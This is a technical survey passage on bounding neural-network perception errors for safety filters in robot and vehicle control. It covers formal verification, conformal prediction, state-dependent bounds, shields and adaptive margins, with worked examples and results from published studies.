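A system with four state components needs far more data. With the same values and a safe set 2 wide in each direction, 20 divisions per component make 160,000 small cubes, and 33 points in each come to about 5 million. But the formula counts only points inside a ball of radius γ, which in four dimensions fills about 31% of the cube around it, so evenly spread data would take about 17 million points. A camera taking 15 pictures a second, like the one in the paper's Segway simulation, would need 13 days to collect them.

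The radius γ can be chosen freely, and 0.05 is a poor choice in four dimensions. A larger radius leaves less of the tolerance for noise, so each ball needs more points but covers far more space. The best value here is about 0.15, which reduces the total to about 1.1 million. Above 0.225, Lγ exceeds the tolerable error and no amount of data is enough.

All these counts depend on the assumed error formula. Dean and colleagues describe the formula as a simplified model and relate it to a bound that holds with high probability for one type of regression on noisy labels. For a deep network, nobody has given values of L and σ that are known to hold, so 17 million images would not by themselves prove a bound on its worst error. The count is more useful as a guide to where a network needs more data.

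### Bounds around the current image

The proofs above must cover every state in advance. *GUARDIAN*, the safety filter against tampered images, instead runs a verifier on board for each new image. The method assumes that an attacker or noise has changed each pixel by no more than a known amount, so the undisturbed image lies in a box around the received one. The verifier bounds the network's outputs over this box, so the bounds contain the output that the undisturbed image would have given.

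Suppose that in the running example the network outputs 0.40 for the received image, and the verifier shows that its output lies between 0.31 and 0.52 for every image in the box. If the network's error on undisturbed images is at most 0.1, the true state lies between 0.21 and 0.62.

The verifier contributes only the range from 0.31 to 0.52, which describes how much a disturbance can change the reading but contains no information about the true state. A network that always returned 0.40 would get a range of zero width for every image, yet its error at x = 1 would be 0.6. Only the 0.1 that *GUARDIAN* assumes relates the reading to the true state.

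Most verification research on perception proves only that a network's answer stays stable around a labelled image, and the label is the only correct answer available for comparison. These local proofs are also hard to combine into one that covers all states. At the edge of a side line in Yang and Rinard's road scene, the brightness changes by 70% of its full range within 10 cm, so a pixel tolerance of 3% covers a sideways movement of only about 4 mm in either direction. Covering the 4 m range of offsets at a single viewing angle would take about 500 labelled images, each with its own proof.

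The two kinds of proof can be combined. A designer with an image model could widen each tile's box by the allowed disturbance to get an error bound that accounts for it. The on-board bound applies only to the current image, so it can be narrow where the network is stable, but it has to be ready before the next control step.

### How large a network the proofs can handle

The networks with a proved error against the true state are small. The parameter counts below follow from the published layer sizes:

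| Case | Input to the network | Parameters | Regions to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road camera | 32 × 32 pixels | 100,000 to 200,000 | 960,000 |
| Fuel gauge | 12 readings | 3,300 | 7,488 |
| Lane marker with generator | 16 × 16 pixels | 8,600, including the generator | 400 |

Each TaxiNet image contains 216,000 numbers, about 200 times as many as an image from the road camera. In 2020, Serrano and colleagues called poor scaling the main drawback of their approach. Sidrane and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their method could not handle networks with a million parameters or more, though they expected that limit to rise as solvers improved. Both assessments are too old to establish the limits of current tools.

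More recent work suggests that verification has become much faster. In 2025, Lin and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to bound their lunar rover's controller in about 18 microseconds per grid point, whereas Tiler had needed 56 milliseconds per tile. The comparison is rough because the controller network has only a few inputs and α,β-CROWN gave looser bounds than an exact solver would. Designers of recent systems that steer by full-size images, such as Leeman and colleagues in 2026, still obtain the error bound from data.

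Whether a verifier can handle a network depends on how much the input varies as well as on the number of parameters. The same network may be easy to verify for a disturbance that changes the mode of very few units, but too hard to verify for all the images from a stretch of road a few centimetres wide. Splitting the stretch into smaller tiles makes each problem easier but creates more of them.

The number of tiles grows fastest when the state gains components. If the road camera could also pitch up and down, and the proof divided the pitch into 100 steps, the 960,000 tiles would become 96 million, and the 15 hours would become about two months at the same speed. A verifier 100 times faster would bring the time back to 15 hours, but adding the height of the sun in another 100 steps would raise it to about two months again. Yang and Rinard expect their method to work well when the state has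 few components, however large the image. For other problems, they suggest verifying selected regions.

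## Error bounds that hold with a stated probability

When a network is too large for a verifier, engineers can still measure its errors on labelled data, but other inputs may produce larger errors. In the fuel gauge study, the largest error found by random sampling was far below the worst case. Conformal prediction uses measured errors to compute a bound that a new error exceeds with at most a probability the designer chooses, so the bound can fail for some inputs. The method treats the network as a black box, so it needs no image model and works for networks of any size.

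### From measured errors to a radius

In the split version of the method, engineers train the network on one part of their data and keep the rest for calibration. The two parts must be separate because a network's errors on its own training images tend to be smaller than on new ones. The calculation then takes three steps:

1. Run the finished network on the k calibration cases and record a score for each, such as the size of the error |x̂ − x|.
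2. Choose δ, the acceptable probability of a miss.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position r = (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. This score is the radius.

If a new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its error is at most the radius with probability at least 1 − δ. This is because its score is equally likely to take any of the k + 1 places in the combined ranking, so it falls among the lowest r with probability at least r/(k + 1), which is at least 1 − δ.

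The argument requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the cases does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, and the distribution can have any shape.

With 19 cases and δ = 0.05, r is 19 and the radius is the largest score. *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction* (Yang, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) points out that with 18 cases, r is larger than k and the radius is infinite. The number of cases k must be at least 1/δ − 1, so δ = 0.001 requires at least 999 cases and δ = 0.000001 requires at least 999,999. At these minimum sizes, a single outlier determines the radius.

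A finite conformal radius can't exceed the largest recorded error, and its guarantee leaves a share δ of new cases without any bound, so the radius is not an estimate of the worst error. Resampling the recorded errors does not provide one either, as Dean, Matni and colleagues warned, because about 63% of the resampled sets contain the largest recorded error and none contains a larger one. Unlike the conformal radius, most generalisation bounds from learning theory contain constants that nobody can measure in practice, an objection the same researchers raised.

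The probability 1 − δ is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. With 999 independent calibration cases and δ = 0.001, about one calibration set in seven gives a radius that new errors exceed more than twice as often as intended. An engineer has only one calibration set and cannot tell whether it is one of these. The sampling formula that DaRePC uses for perception contracts guards against such sets, which is one reason it requires so many samples.

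### One reading and a whole run

A safety filter needs the perception error to stay within its bound at every moment. A camera that takes 15 pictures a second takes 1,000 in about 67 seconds. If the error on each picture has a 99.9% chance of staying within the bound, and misses are independent, the chance that all 1,000 errors stay within it is only 37%.

Yang and colleagues, who by their own account were the first to bring conformal prediction into perception-based control, calibrate single readings. They place a grid over the states, draw many noisy measurements at each grid state from a simulator, and compute a radius for each. Their bound for all states is

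largest radius on the grid + (Lp·Lq + 1)·η,

where Lp and Lq are the Lipschitz constants of the sensor and the network, and η is the greatest distance from any state to the grid. The probability then holds at each state separately. This takes at least 999 measurements per grid state for δ = 0.001, and it brings back the Lipschitz constants that conformal prediction otherwise avoids. If Lp·Lq is 9 and η is 0.01, the second term adds 0.1 to the radius.

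The controller is an MR-CBF filter that holds each input until the next update. The designer builds the filter to tolerate a total error of Δ, chosen to be larger than the bound. If the state never moves faster than F, the held input remains safe for (Δ − bound)/F. In the running example, with Δ = 0.2, a bound of 0.1 and a top speed of 2, the filter needs a new reading every 0.05 time units. If the bound is larger, the designer must either update the input more often or increase Δ, which leaves the filter fewer inputs to choose from.

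Each update also adds a chance that the bound fails. Over m updates, the guaranteed probability is (1 − δ)ᵐ, provided the sensor noise is independent from one update to the next. Guaranteeing 95% over 1,000 updates requires a δ of about 0.00005, which takes roughly 19,500 measurements at each grid state. The method was tested in simulation on a tenth-scale racing car, whose network estimates the car's state from 64 LiDAR beams.

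Errors in successive pictures usually resemble each other, so it is hard to justify assuming they are independent. The union bound, which adds up the miss probabilities of all readings, still holds without independence. Keeping the total at 0.001 over 1,000 readings limits each reading's miss probability to one in a million, which requires 999,999 calibration cases.

Scoring whole runs avoids this problem. Each run's score is its largest error, so each run counts as one case. For δ = 0.001, 999 runs are enough, however many pictures each run contains and however strongly neighbouring errors depend on each other. Only the runs have to be exchangeable. Suppose that, in the running example, the largest error across 999 runs is 0.42. The controller u = −2x̂ tolerates 0.5, so the next run stays in the safe set with probability at least 99.9%.

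At 67 seconds each, collecting 999 runs takes about 18.5 hours and collecting 999,999 takes more than two years. The guarantee covers only runs of the calibrated length. A fleet that makes 1,000 runs a day at δ = 0.001 can average up to one run a day in which the error exceeds the radius.

### Barrier-value functions with a calibrated radius

*Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) applies whole-run scoring to Hamilton-Jacobi analysis. A control barrier-value function is the value function of a game between controller and disturbance, except that the safety margin l at a future time s is multiplied by e^(γ(s − t)), where t is the present and γ is a constant the designer chooses. With this factor, some input within the motors' limits can keep the value from falling faster than the rate γ allows. A safety filter can therefore use the function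 as its barrier, and the designer does not have to guess one.

The filter has only an estimate of the state, so the method makes three adjustments. It first enlarges the radius slightly to allow for error growth between sampling times. It then replaces l at the estimate with the lowest l at any state within the enlarged radius, which for obstacle avoidance amounts to enlarging the obstacles. Finally, it solves the game for the estimator's equations of motion, treating the effect of noise and estimation error as a disturbance. If the error stays within the original radius at the sampling times, the true state stays safe throughout the run.

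In the test, a simulated vehicle had to steer around circular obstacles of radius 2 for 5 seconds. It measured its position with noise of up to 0.1 along each axis and estimated its velocity. Jahanshahi and Chen chose δ = 0.05 and took the 476th smallest of 500 run scores, which was 0.0742. With samples every 0.02 seconds, the union bound would have required at least 5,019 runs.

The radius enlarges each obstacle by less than 4%, and most of the caution comes from elsewhere. The disturbance in the estimator's model can be as large as 0.41, and almost two thirds of this comes from the bound on measurement noise. In the run Jahanshahi and Chen show, the vehicle passed through a gap between the enlarged obstacles and reached its goal. They report that safety exceeded the 95% target and attribute this to their worst-case assumptions, but they give no rate. The test used no camera or network.

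Two of the assumptions fail for some permitted disturbances. The allowance for error growth between samples assumes a rate of 0.0146 per second, but the permitted disturbance of 0.1 can change the velocity error faster than that. Correcting this would add only about 0.01 to the radius, because the samples are close together. The second problem is more serious. The estimator never corrects its velocity estimate, so a steady disturbance of 0.1 makes the velocity error alone exceed 0.0742 after three quarters of a second. The calibration runs used random disturbances, which largely cancel out. The 95% probability therefore applies to runs with random disturbances of this kind, not to every disturbance within the stated limit.

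A calibrated radius can also set the safety margin of a planner. For a car that follows another by camera, *Safe ACC Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) combines an ensemble of networks with conformal prediction and feeds the resulting bounds to a predictive controller that sets the car's acceleration.

### Where an average hides a bad state

A bound can cover 95% of readings overall but far fewer in some states. The network in the earlier example is wrong by 0.05 on most images and by 0.9 at a patch of glare near x = 1. If 1% of the calibration readings come from the patch, the radius for δ = 0.05 is 0.05. That radius covers 99% of all readings, more than required, but none of the readings at the patch.

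Scoring whole runs does not solve this problem. If 4% of runs reach the patch, the other 96% have a score of 0.05, and with enough calibration runs the radius is still 0.05. Every run that reaches the patch then has an error 18 times as large as the filter assumes. Jahanshahi and Chen acknowledge that their guarantee covers all sampling times of a run but is an average over runs, and does not hold for a particular state or trajectory.

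No finite calibration set can guarantee coverage in every state without further assumptions, because the calibration cases may all miss a small region where the errors are large. Yang and colleagues use their Lipschitz constants to account for such regions. Others divide the states into regions and calibrate each separately.

### Bounds that vary with the state

A single radius is also larger than necessary in most places if the errors are large in only a few. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides the states into M regions. It scores a run in each region by the run's largest error there, and calibrates that region's radius with a miss probability of δ/M. By the union bound, all errors of a run stay within their regional radii with probability at least 1 − δ. A reachability tool then computes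 which states the system can reach, using these radii as worst-case error limits.

With more regions, each needs a stricter quantile. With 1,500 runs and δ = 0.05, a single region uses the 1,426th smallest score, whereas each of seven regions uses the 1,491st. The division helps only if it separates places with small errors from places with large ones. A search algorithm chose the regions, giving extra weight to states that runs visit often or early, since an early error has more time to grow in the reachability computation. The search used 500 runs, and calibration used a separate 1,500.

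They tested the method on Mountain Car, a benchmark in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images, while the controller received the exact velocity. For a guarantee of 95% over 90 time steps, the results were as follows:

| Error bound | Largest reachable set | Computing time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| One radius for all states | 0.939 | 1,066 |
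| Radius that varies with time | 0.225 | 1,044 |
| Two chosen regions | 0.456 | 2,405 |
| Three chosen regions | 0.203 | 2,084 |
| Seven chosen regions | 0.115 | 5,249 |
| Seven equal regions | 0.203 | 9,745 |

With seven chosen regions, the largest reachable set was half the size it was with the time-based method, but the computation took five times as long. When a reachable set overlaps several regions, the tool must follow each possibility separately. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) merge overlapping branches, which makes the sets somewhat larger but keeps the number of branches manageable. They also let the miss probability differ between regions while keeping the guarantee for the whole run. They extended the method to a tenth-scale racing car with LiDAR, using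 two-dimensional regions, and again obtained smaller reachable sets than the time-based method.

Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, use a safety filter with a different error radius for each region. A robot follows another by camera and must keep it between 0.3 and 3 m away and within the camera's field of view. The position estimate is less accurate near the edge of the view. Suganda and Hu define three regions by how close the estimate is to violating a limit, and allow miss probabilities of 0.01 near the limits, 0.10 further in and 0.45 in the interior. The filter subtracts the active radius, scaled by a Lipschitz constant, from each barrier function. A short transition between regions prevents abrupt changes in the margin.

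They calibrated on 450 runs and compared four versions in 100 simulated trials each:

| Version | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| No allowance for error | 4% |
| One radius, calibrated in the interior | 23% |
| One radius, calibrated near the limits | 73% |
| Regional radii | 95% |

The large single radius failed mainly because the filter often had no input that satisfied its conditions, so both too much and too little caution caused failures here. The formal guarantee for the regional version is only 1 − (0.01 + 0.10 + 0.45) = 44%. Suganda and Hu explain that the proof counts every miss as a possible failure, although a miss in the interior is usually harmless. The observed 95% success rate comes from one simulated course, and the theorem does not guarantee it for another.

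The proof also has a gap. It assumes that the filter keeps the tightened barrier positive at the estimate, which would follow if the estimate moved according to the robots' equations of motion. But the bearing estimate comes from a classifier with 21 angles about 4° apart, so it jumps. Jahanshahi and Chen avoid this gap by giving the estimator its own model with a disturbance.

### Shields for sets of possible states

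For a classifier, which has no error radius, conformal prediction can produce a set of classes that contains the true one with probability 1 − δ. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses such sets for a taxiing task with five position classes and three heading classes. The method first computes a shield, which lists the permitted actions for each state. An action is on the list if the probability of failure within the next five steps is at most λ, assuming perfect perception and the best possible later actions. On board, the shield permits an action only if it is on the list for every state in the predicted set.

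Per-step guarantees also weaken quickly over many steps here. With perfect perception, their theorem bounds the probability of failure within n steps by 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, provided the shield always permits some action. For λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, the bound is 96%.

Scarbro and colleagues used 5,500 images from a small robot in a simulated taxiway, 15% of them for calibration. They set the coverage to 95%, 99% or 99.5% and used a model checker to calculate what would happen over up to 30 steps. The conformal shields generally made failure less likely than a shield that relies on a single predicted class. But higher coverage produced larger sets, which more often left the robot with no permitted action. At 95% coverage, the robot got stuck only slightly more often than with the single-class shield and completed more runs. At 99% and 99.5%, it got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than with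 the single-class shield.

These calculations do not guarantee safety, because the researchers took the calibration images at random positions on the taxiway, whereas in operation the shield's decisions influence which positions the robot reaches. The researchers propose collecting new data with the shielded system, recalibrating and repeating, but leave open whether this leads to a guarantee.

When a controller uses a conformal radius, changing the radius changes the controller, which can change the errors the radius is meant to bound. Waite and colleagues avoid this problem by collecting all runs with the controller they want to verify and leaving that controller unchanged. Jahanshahi and Chen recalibrate until the radius settles. Recalibration makes no difference in their example because the control input doesn't affect the estimation error, but a camera's error usually depends on where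 the controller steers.

In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2025) calibrate pre-trained object detectors so that the guarantee still holds when using the detector's outputs changes which states the robot visits. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey, also covers a method that treats the whole environment as the random draw. Scoring each environment by the largest error at any position the robot could take in it removes the controller's influence, because the score is the same whichever route the robot chooses. However, each environment then counts as a single case, so δ = 0.001 requires at least 999 environments.

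## Where the needed bound cannot be certified

The safety argument requires the network's error to stay within the tolerable limit in every state the system reaches. A verifier can prove this for small networks and modelled images, and calibration can support it for most runs of a larger network. But in many systems, neither method gives the bound the controller needs. The table lists six causes and shows whether three possible remedies help.

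| Cause | More data | A better verifier | A different controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can describe all the images formally | Makes the image model more realistic, never complete | No | No |
| Different states look the same | No | No | Yes, with memory or another sensor |
| The detector misses or invents an object | Makes errors rarer | Only for modelled scenes | Yes, for short gaps |
| The system meets new states, weather or places | Yes, for conditions someone foresaw | Only for modelled conditions | For new states, but not for weather |
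| The tolerable error is too small | Only down to the bias of the labels | No | Often |
| The constants in the proof come from samples | Narrows the gap | For the network, but not for the scene | Sometimes |

### Proofs about modelled images

Yang and Rinard know every image their proof has to cover because they wrote the process that turns states into images. In their simulation, each pixel shows a single point of the scene, the road is flat, the sky is black, and the camera's height never changes.

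The proved limit of 63 cm on the network's offset error does not extend to photographs of a street, even one with the same dimensions. The proof does not account for each pixel collecting light from a patch of road, the camera sinking slightly when the car brakes, or the shadows, tar repairs and other cars on real roads.

If a second network is trained to generate the images, someone still has to show that, for every image the real camera could take in each state, the generator can produce that image or one that misleads the perception network just as badly. Proving this would require the missing formal description.

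*Refining Perception Contracts* uses no image model and treats the environment and the perception system as black boxes that engineers can only run and observe. It lists lighting direction, lens flare and surface reflectivity among the factors that affect an image. A faster verifier would not help here, because it would still need a defined set of images to search.

This obstacle is fundamental on the open road but less severe where engineers control the surroundings. In a warehouse, they can hold the lighting constant, repaint the lines and keep people out, which brings the scene closer to the model.

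### States that look the same

Dean and colleagues assume that a function q recovers the state from each measurement, so q(p(x)) = x, where p maps states to measurements. This assumption fails whenever two states produce the same image. As in the earlier tiling example, the reading for one of them is then wrong by at least half the distance between them. In the running example with h = 1 − x², the MR-CBF formula gives a maximum tolerable error of 0.112, so a network cannot meet the required bound if two states 0.23 apart produce the same image.

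Some ambiguity in images is harmless. Yang and Rinard's road looks the same at every point along its length, so an image does not show how far the car has driven, but a lane-keeping controller does not need that distance. A single image does not normally show speed either, so Dean, Matni and colleagues have the network estimate only the part of the state that an image shows, and have the controller estimate the rest from a series of readings.

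Glare and occlusion are worse because they remove information the controller needs. In the automated landing study, glare hid the runway points that the network relies on. More training might teach a network to find faint points, but the image doesn't contain the points where bright light has driven the pixels to their maximum value.

The MR-CBF safety proof uses only the error bound ε, not the function q, so the theorem would still hold for an ambiguous camera if the ambiguity were small enough. The invertibility assumption matters more for learning. Dean and colleagues write the error as the difference between q and the learned map, which suggests that enough good data can make it as small as necessary. Without an exact inverse, the error has a floor that no amount of data can lower, and a verifier cannot certify a bound below it.

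A controller with memory can sometimes stay safe despite the ambiguity. Suppose the scene in the running example is mirror-symmetric, so the camera shows the distance |x| exactly but not which side x is on. No memoryless controller works, because the two edges look the same but need opposite inputs.

Now suppose the distance is 0.5, a picture arrives every 0.25 time units, and the controller applies u = −1 until the next picture. The new distance is 0.36 if the state was 0.5, and 0.93 if it was −0.5. This shows which side the state is on, and the controller can steer back from either side. The test works because the ambiguity has a known form, whereas the earlier argument that memory does not help concerned arbitrary errors. If the state starts too close to the edge, the test could push it out. Dean and colleagues leave measurements without an inverse to future work and suggest estimators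 such as Kalman filters, which combine successive measurements with a model of the motion.

### Missed and invented objects

An error radius bounds the difference between two values of the same quantity. If the state includes the distance to the car ahead and the detector finds no car, the estimate lacks a component that the true state has, and x̂ − x is undefined. An engineer could enter a default distance, but the size of the error would then depend on the default chosen. The error is also undefined when the detector reports a car that is not there, because the estimate then has a component that the true state lacks.

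Miao and colleagues show such a case in the CARLA driving simulator, where the object detector YOLO v8n misses a vehicle in rain and fog. A cruise controller that brakes according to the measured distance then has no measurement to use. The tests in *ATOM-CBF* avoid this problem because they always contain exactly one obstacle, whose radius the filter knows.

A controller can absorb a missed object if the detector misses it only briefly. Suppose a car is 30 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s. Braking at 5 m/s² removes the difference in speed within 10 m, so the car can close another 20 m before it has to brake. That takes 2 seconds, or 30 camera frames at 15 per second. The detector must therefore meet a limit on consecutive misses, but this limit does not bound distance errors.

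More training data makes misses rarer, but fog can cause a miss in every image for minutes. A verifier can prove recognition only for modelled scenes, such as the simulated road sign. A second sensor that works in fog, such as radar, helps more than extra training data. So does a controller that treats space as occupied until perception has identified it as free, because an invented object then only slows the vehicle. The perception system must still never label occupied space as free. An error radius cannot describe this failure, but other kinds of requirement can.

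### New states, new weather and new places

A network's errors can change when the controller changes, because a new controller takes the machine to new states. Designers can limit this effect by keeping the machine near the network's training data, as Dean, Matni and colleagues do for linear systems. *ATOM-CBF* lists other methods, including barrier functions that confine a machine to familiar states and fallback controllers that take over when an unfamiliar input arrives. It notes that these methods can fail if unfamiliar inputs are unavoidable or the reaction comes too late. For example, steering often can't avoid weather such as fog.

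Safety can drop sharply when obstacles differ from those in the training data. *ATOM-CBF* tested a simulated F1Tenth car, a one-tenth-scale racing car, whose network estimates the distance and direction of an obstacle from 1,080 LiDAR beams. The network was trained on circular obstacles with radii of 0.1 to 0.5 m. With a standard CBF filter, the car had no collisions in 1,000 runs with such circles, but it collided in 18% of runs with squares, triangles and stars whose sides measured 1.5 to 2 m.

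A second test used a simulated four-legged robot with a colour camera. The robot had learned from high-contrast scenes with a sphere. It collided in 2% of 100 runs in familiar scenes, but in 97% when the obstacle was a cube in a washed-out scene that imitated dense fog.

Miao and colleagues combined three road shapes, three controllers and six weather conditions into 54 driving scenarios. The car completed all of them safely when it received the true state. With learned perception, it completed the nine scenarios in clear weather, but either hit the car ahead or left its lane in all 45 with fog and rain. The researchers had looked for extreme weather that makes perception fail, so the results show how far safety can fall, but not how often that happens on real roads.

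Dean, Matni and colleagues assume that the image depends only on the state. They note that many of their results extend to random effects, such as pixel noise, brightness changes and small occlusions, if the perception map's response to them is bounded. Fog would qualify if someone could bound how far it shifts the readings, but no such bound is available. More data helps with conditions that someone has thought of, but unanticipated conditions remain a fundamental obstacle.

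### A tolerable error that is too small

A controller may require a smaller perception error than the best sensor can achieve or the labels can confirm. Dean and colleagues trained their Segway's perception on labels with random noise of standard deviation 0.1, while the filter assumed errors of at most 0.2. Regression averages much of this noise out, so the network can be more accurate than its labels. But an engineer with only these labels could not confirm that it stays within the limit, because label noise would make even a perfect network appear to be wrong by more than 0.2 in about 5% of comparisons for each measured quantity.

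The averaging works only if the noise has a mean of zero, as the regression bound in the paper assumes. A constant offset in the labelling sensor carries over into the network's estimates. If the labels in the running example were all 0.1 too high, only 0.012 of the tolerable 0.112 would be left for all other errors. With the constants used earlier, an engineer would then need nearly half a million evenly spread images, even at the best choice of radius, instead of about 660. If the offset exceeded 0.112, no number of images would be enough. A more accurate labelling sensor, such as motion capture, would solve the problem.

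In other cases, the barrier condition makes the limit small. In the cubic example from Tan and colleagues, the input has no effect on h at the edge of the safe set, and the formula allows an error of only 0.018 there. A camera accurate to 0.05 would fail this limit, but a set-based filter can still find an input that is safe for every possible state. An engineer should check whether a different filter works with the present camera before buying a better one.

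The tolerable error can also be zero. Dean and colleagues note that any valid CBF becomes an MR-CBF once the error is small enough, so on a bounded safe set, a tolerance of zero means that the barrier function is not valid for the available motors. If the input in the running example cannot exceed 1 in size, the strongest push at the edge only balances the drift, and the formula gives a tolerance of zero. A stronger motor or a smaller safe set would help, but a better network would not. The limit is fundamental only if no controller can keep the system safe, as with errors of 1 or more in the running example.

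### Constants that come from samples

Even a bound that appears to meet the requirement may rest on constants that nobody has proved. *ATOM-CBF* estimates its Lipschitz constants from the steepest slope on a grid, as Dean and colleagues did. Its barrier function is

h = |θ| − arcsin(r/d),

where d is the distance to the obstacle, r is the obstacle's radius and θ is the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the obstacle. The function is positive when the car does not point at the obstacle.

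For the F1Tenth car, α(h) = 4h, and the published Lipschitz constant of this term is 4.00. The heading alone contributes this much, since h changes by 1 per radian of heading. But h also depends on the distance d to the obstacle's centre. For an obstacle of radius r, the slope is r/(d√(d² − r²)), which grows without limit as the car approaches the obstacle. At 1.2 m from the centre of an obstacle with a radius of 1 m, the constant for heading and distance together would have to be about 6.4. No finite constant covers the whole safe set, and a grid can't reveal this because the steepest slope between its points is always finite.

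Engineers can avoid this error without new data. The barrier function and the equations of motion are formulas, so engineers can use calculus to bound their slopes and exclude the region where the slope is too steep. Verification tools can also bound how sharply a network reacts to its input. Only the function that turns states into images has no formula, so the difficulty there is again the missing description of images. That function may not even be continuous. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, a few centimetres of movement change a whole patch of the image.

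Perception contracts have a similar weakness, because engineers only estimate from samples how often real readings satisfy the contract. More samples make this estimate more precise for the sampled mix of states and conditions, but not for a different mix.

### Widening the margin on unfamiliar inputs

Some methods adjust the controller while it runs, for cases where no fixed bound will hold. *ATOM-CBF* (Kai Yun and Navid Azizan, November 2025) uses the MR-CBF condition but replaces the fixed ε with a margin that grows when an input looks unfamiliar. It needs no labels or knowledge of the new conditions at run time.

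The method relies on a detector that gives each input an uncertainty score. The researchers tried two:

- A deep ensemble consists of five networks with the same structure but different random starting weights. The score is the variance of their outputs, so it is high when the networks disagree.
- SCOD works with a single trained network. It stores a compressed summary of how the training data constrain the network's weights, and gives a high score to inputs that do not fit this summary.

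Calibration turns the score into an error margin. The researchers run the network on labelled data from familiar conditions and divide each error by the corresponding score. The margin for a new input is its score multiplied by the largest ratio. For the F1Tenth car with SCOD, the largest ratio for distance was 0.0369 and the average score was 4.28, for a typical margin of 0.16 m. The average score on unfamiliar obstacles was about 2.5 times as high, so the margin grew to roughly 0.4 m.

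Each row below gives the results of 1,000 runs. The last two columns give the share of time steps in which the margin covered the true value.

| Filter and obstacles | Reached goal | Stuck | Collided | Distance covered | Direction covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBF, familiar | 100% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Standard CBF, unfamiliar | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% | – | – |
| Adaptive with SCOD, unfamiliar | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% | 20.6% | 54.4% |
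| Adaptive with ensemble, unfamiliar | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% | 70.3% | 99.99% |

Both adaptive filters prevented all collisions, but the ensemble left the car stuck in two thirds of the runs. This follows from the published constants. To hold its heading, the car has to point away from the obstacle by an extra angle that, in radians, roughly equals the combined margin for distance and direction. This angle is about 10° on familiar inputs, and with SCOD it grows to about 25° on unfamiliar ones. The ensemble's scores often rose tenfold or more, which would require an extra angle of over 115°, so the car would have to face away from its goal.

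In the four-legged robot test, both adaptive filters cut collisions from 97% to zero in 100 runs. The robot had no goal to reach, so the test could not measure how much the extra caution reduced progress.

The SCOD result depends on discarding calibration cases whose score is more than one standard deviation from the average, about 15% of the 40,000 cases, before computing the largest ratio. The researchers do this because a few cases combine a very low score with a substantial error and would make the margin too large. When they widened the filter to five standard deviations, the distance ratio more than doubled, and only 28.3% of runs reached the goal. But a low score with a substantial error is the combination that makes such a detector dangerous, and because the filter removes such cases, the margin does not bound the error even on all the familiar data.

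### Acting on the riskiest possible state

Miao and colleagues leave the controller unchanged and correct the reading it receives. At each step, their method infers a set of states that could have produced the reading, picks the riskiest, and gives the controller the reading a perfect sensor would produce in that state. In the running example, if a reading of 0.5 could come from any state between 0.1 and 0.9, the controller u = −2x̂ would receive 0.9 and apply −1.8 instead of −1.

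To learn the sets, they drove a car in the CARLA simulator for three hours in 20 weather conditions and recorded 5,000 pairs of true states and readings. They trained a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. Each run draws new weights and gives a slightly different state, so repeated runs on the same reading produce a set of states.

They prove that the corrected system stays in its invariant set if the controller is safe with perfect readings, the inferred set always contains the true state, and the measure of risk is monotone. A measure is monotone if an input that is safe in one state is also safe in every less risky state.

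Monotone risk is plausible for the distance to the car ahead, since braking that is enough at 20 m is also enough at 30 m. The assumption is doubtful for lane keeping, where the paper's example measures risk by the distance from the lane centre. A car near the right edge has to steer left, but the same steering could take a car near the left edge out of its lane.

In the running example, when the reading is just above zero and errors can reach ε, the riskiest possible state is about +ε, so the controller pushes left. If the true state is −ε and the next picture arrives 0.25 time units later, the state will have moved to −1.85ε by then. The correction therefore raises the tolerable error only from 0.5 to 0.54. With continuous readings, the controller would tolerate any error below 1, because it could reverse as soon as the readings changed sign.

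In the driving tests, the correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and kept all nine safe ones safe. The corrected runs took on average 2.8% longer than runs with perfect readings, so the car did not become safe by driving very slowly. Miao and colleagues found in the logs of the other 12 scenarios that the inferred set had not always contained the true state. On test data, it contained the true state for 91.2% of readings.

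Nine of the 12 failures occurred with a steering controller based on the Pure Pursuit method, three with one based on the Stanley method, and none with a simple geometric controller. All three controllers used the same perception system and learned sets. The choice of controller therefore affected either how often the sets missed the true state or how harmful a miss was, but 15 bad-weather scenarios per controller are too few to tell which.

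### If the detector of unfamiliar inputs errs

An unfamiliar input with a low score gets the same margin as a familiar one. The adaptive filter then behaves like an MR-CBF filter with a fixed ε, and the MR-CBF theorem applies only if the true error is within that margin. In the F1Tenth test with SCOD, the margin failed to cover the true distance in 79% of time steps, so this condition almost certainly failed for much of the test. There were no collisions, but the theorem does not explain why. Part of the reason may be that many errors were harmless, since an obstacle that appears closer than it is makes the filter more conservative.

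The paper also reports that SCOD gave a randomly chosen unfamiliar scan a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one about 96% of the time. This figure measures only the order of the scores, but safety depends on whether the margin is large enough. *ATOM-CBF* calls its safety assurances empirical and states that they depend on the detector's ability to recognise new inputs.

A guarantee can include the detector's measured failure rate, but that rate holds only for inputs like the labelled unfamiliar examples used to measure it. Conformal prediction has the same limit, because its guarantee requires new cases to come from the same source as the calibration data. No failure rate can be measured for a kind of input that nobody has sampled, and more data of other kinds or a better detector cannot change that.

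A weaker guarantee can still hold when errors are isolated. The theorem of Miao and colleagues works one step at a time, so it applies again as soon as the inferred set contains the true state, if that state is still in the invariant set. How many errors in a row a system can tolerate depends on its margin. In the running example, with a picture every 0.25 time units and inputs limited to ±2, a state within 0.33 of the centre is sure to stay in the safe set after one arbitrarily wrong reading. No state is sure to stay there after two in a row, and fog or glare usually affects more than one picture.
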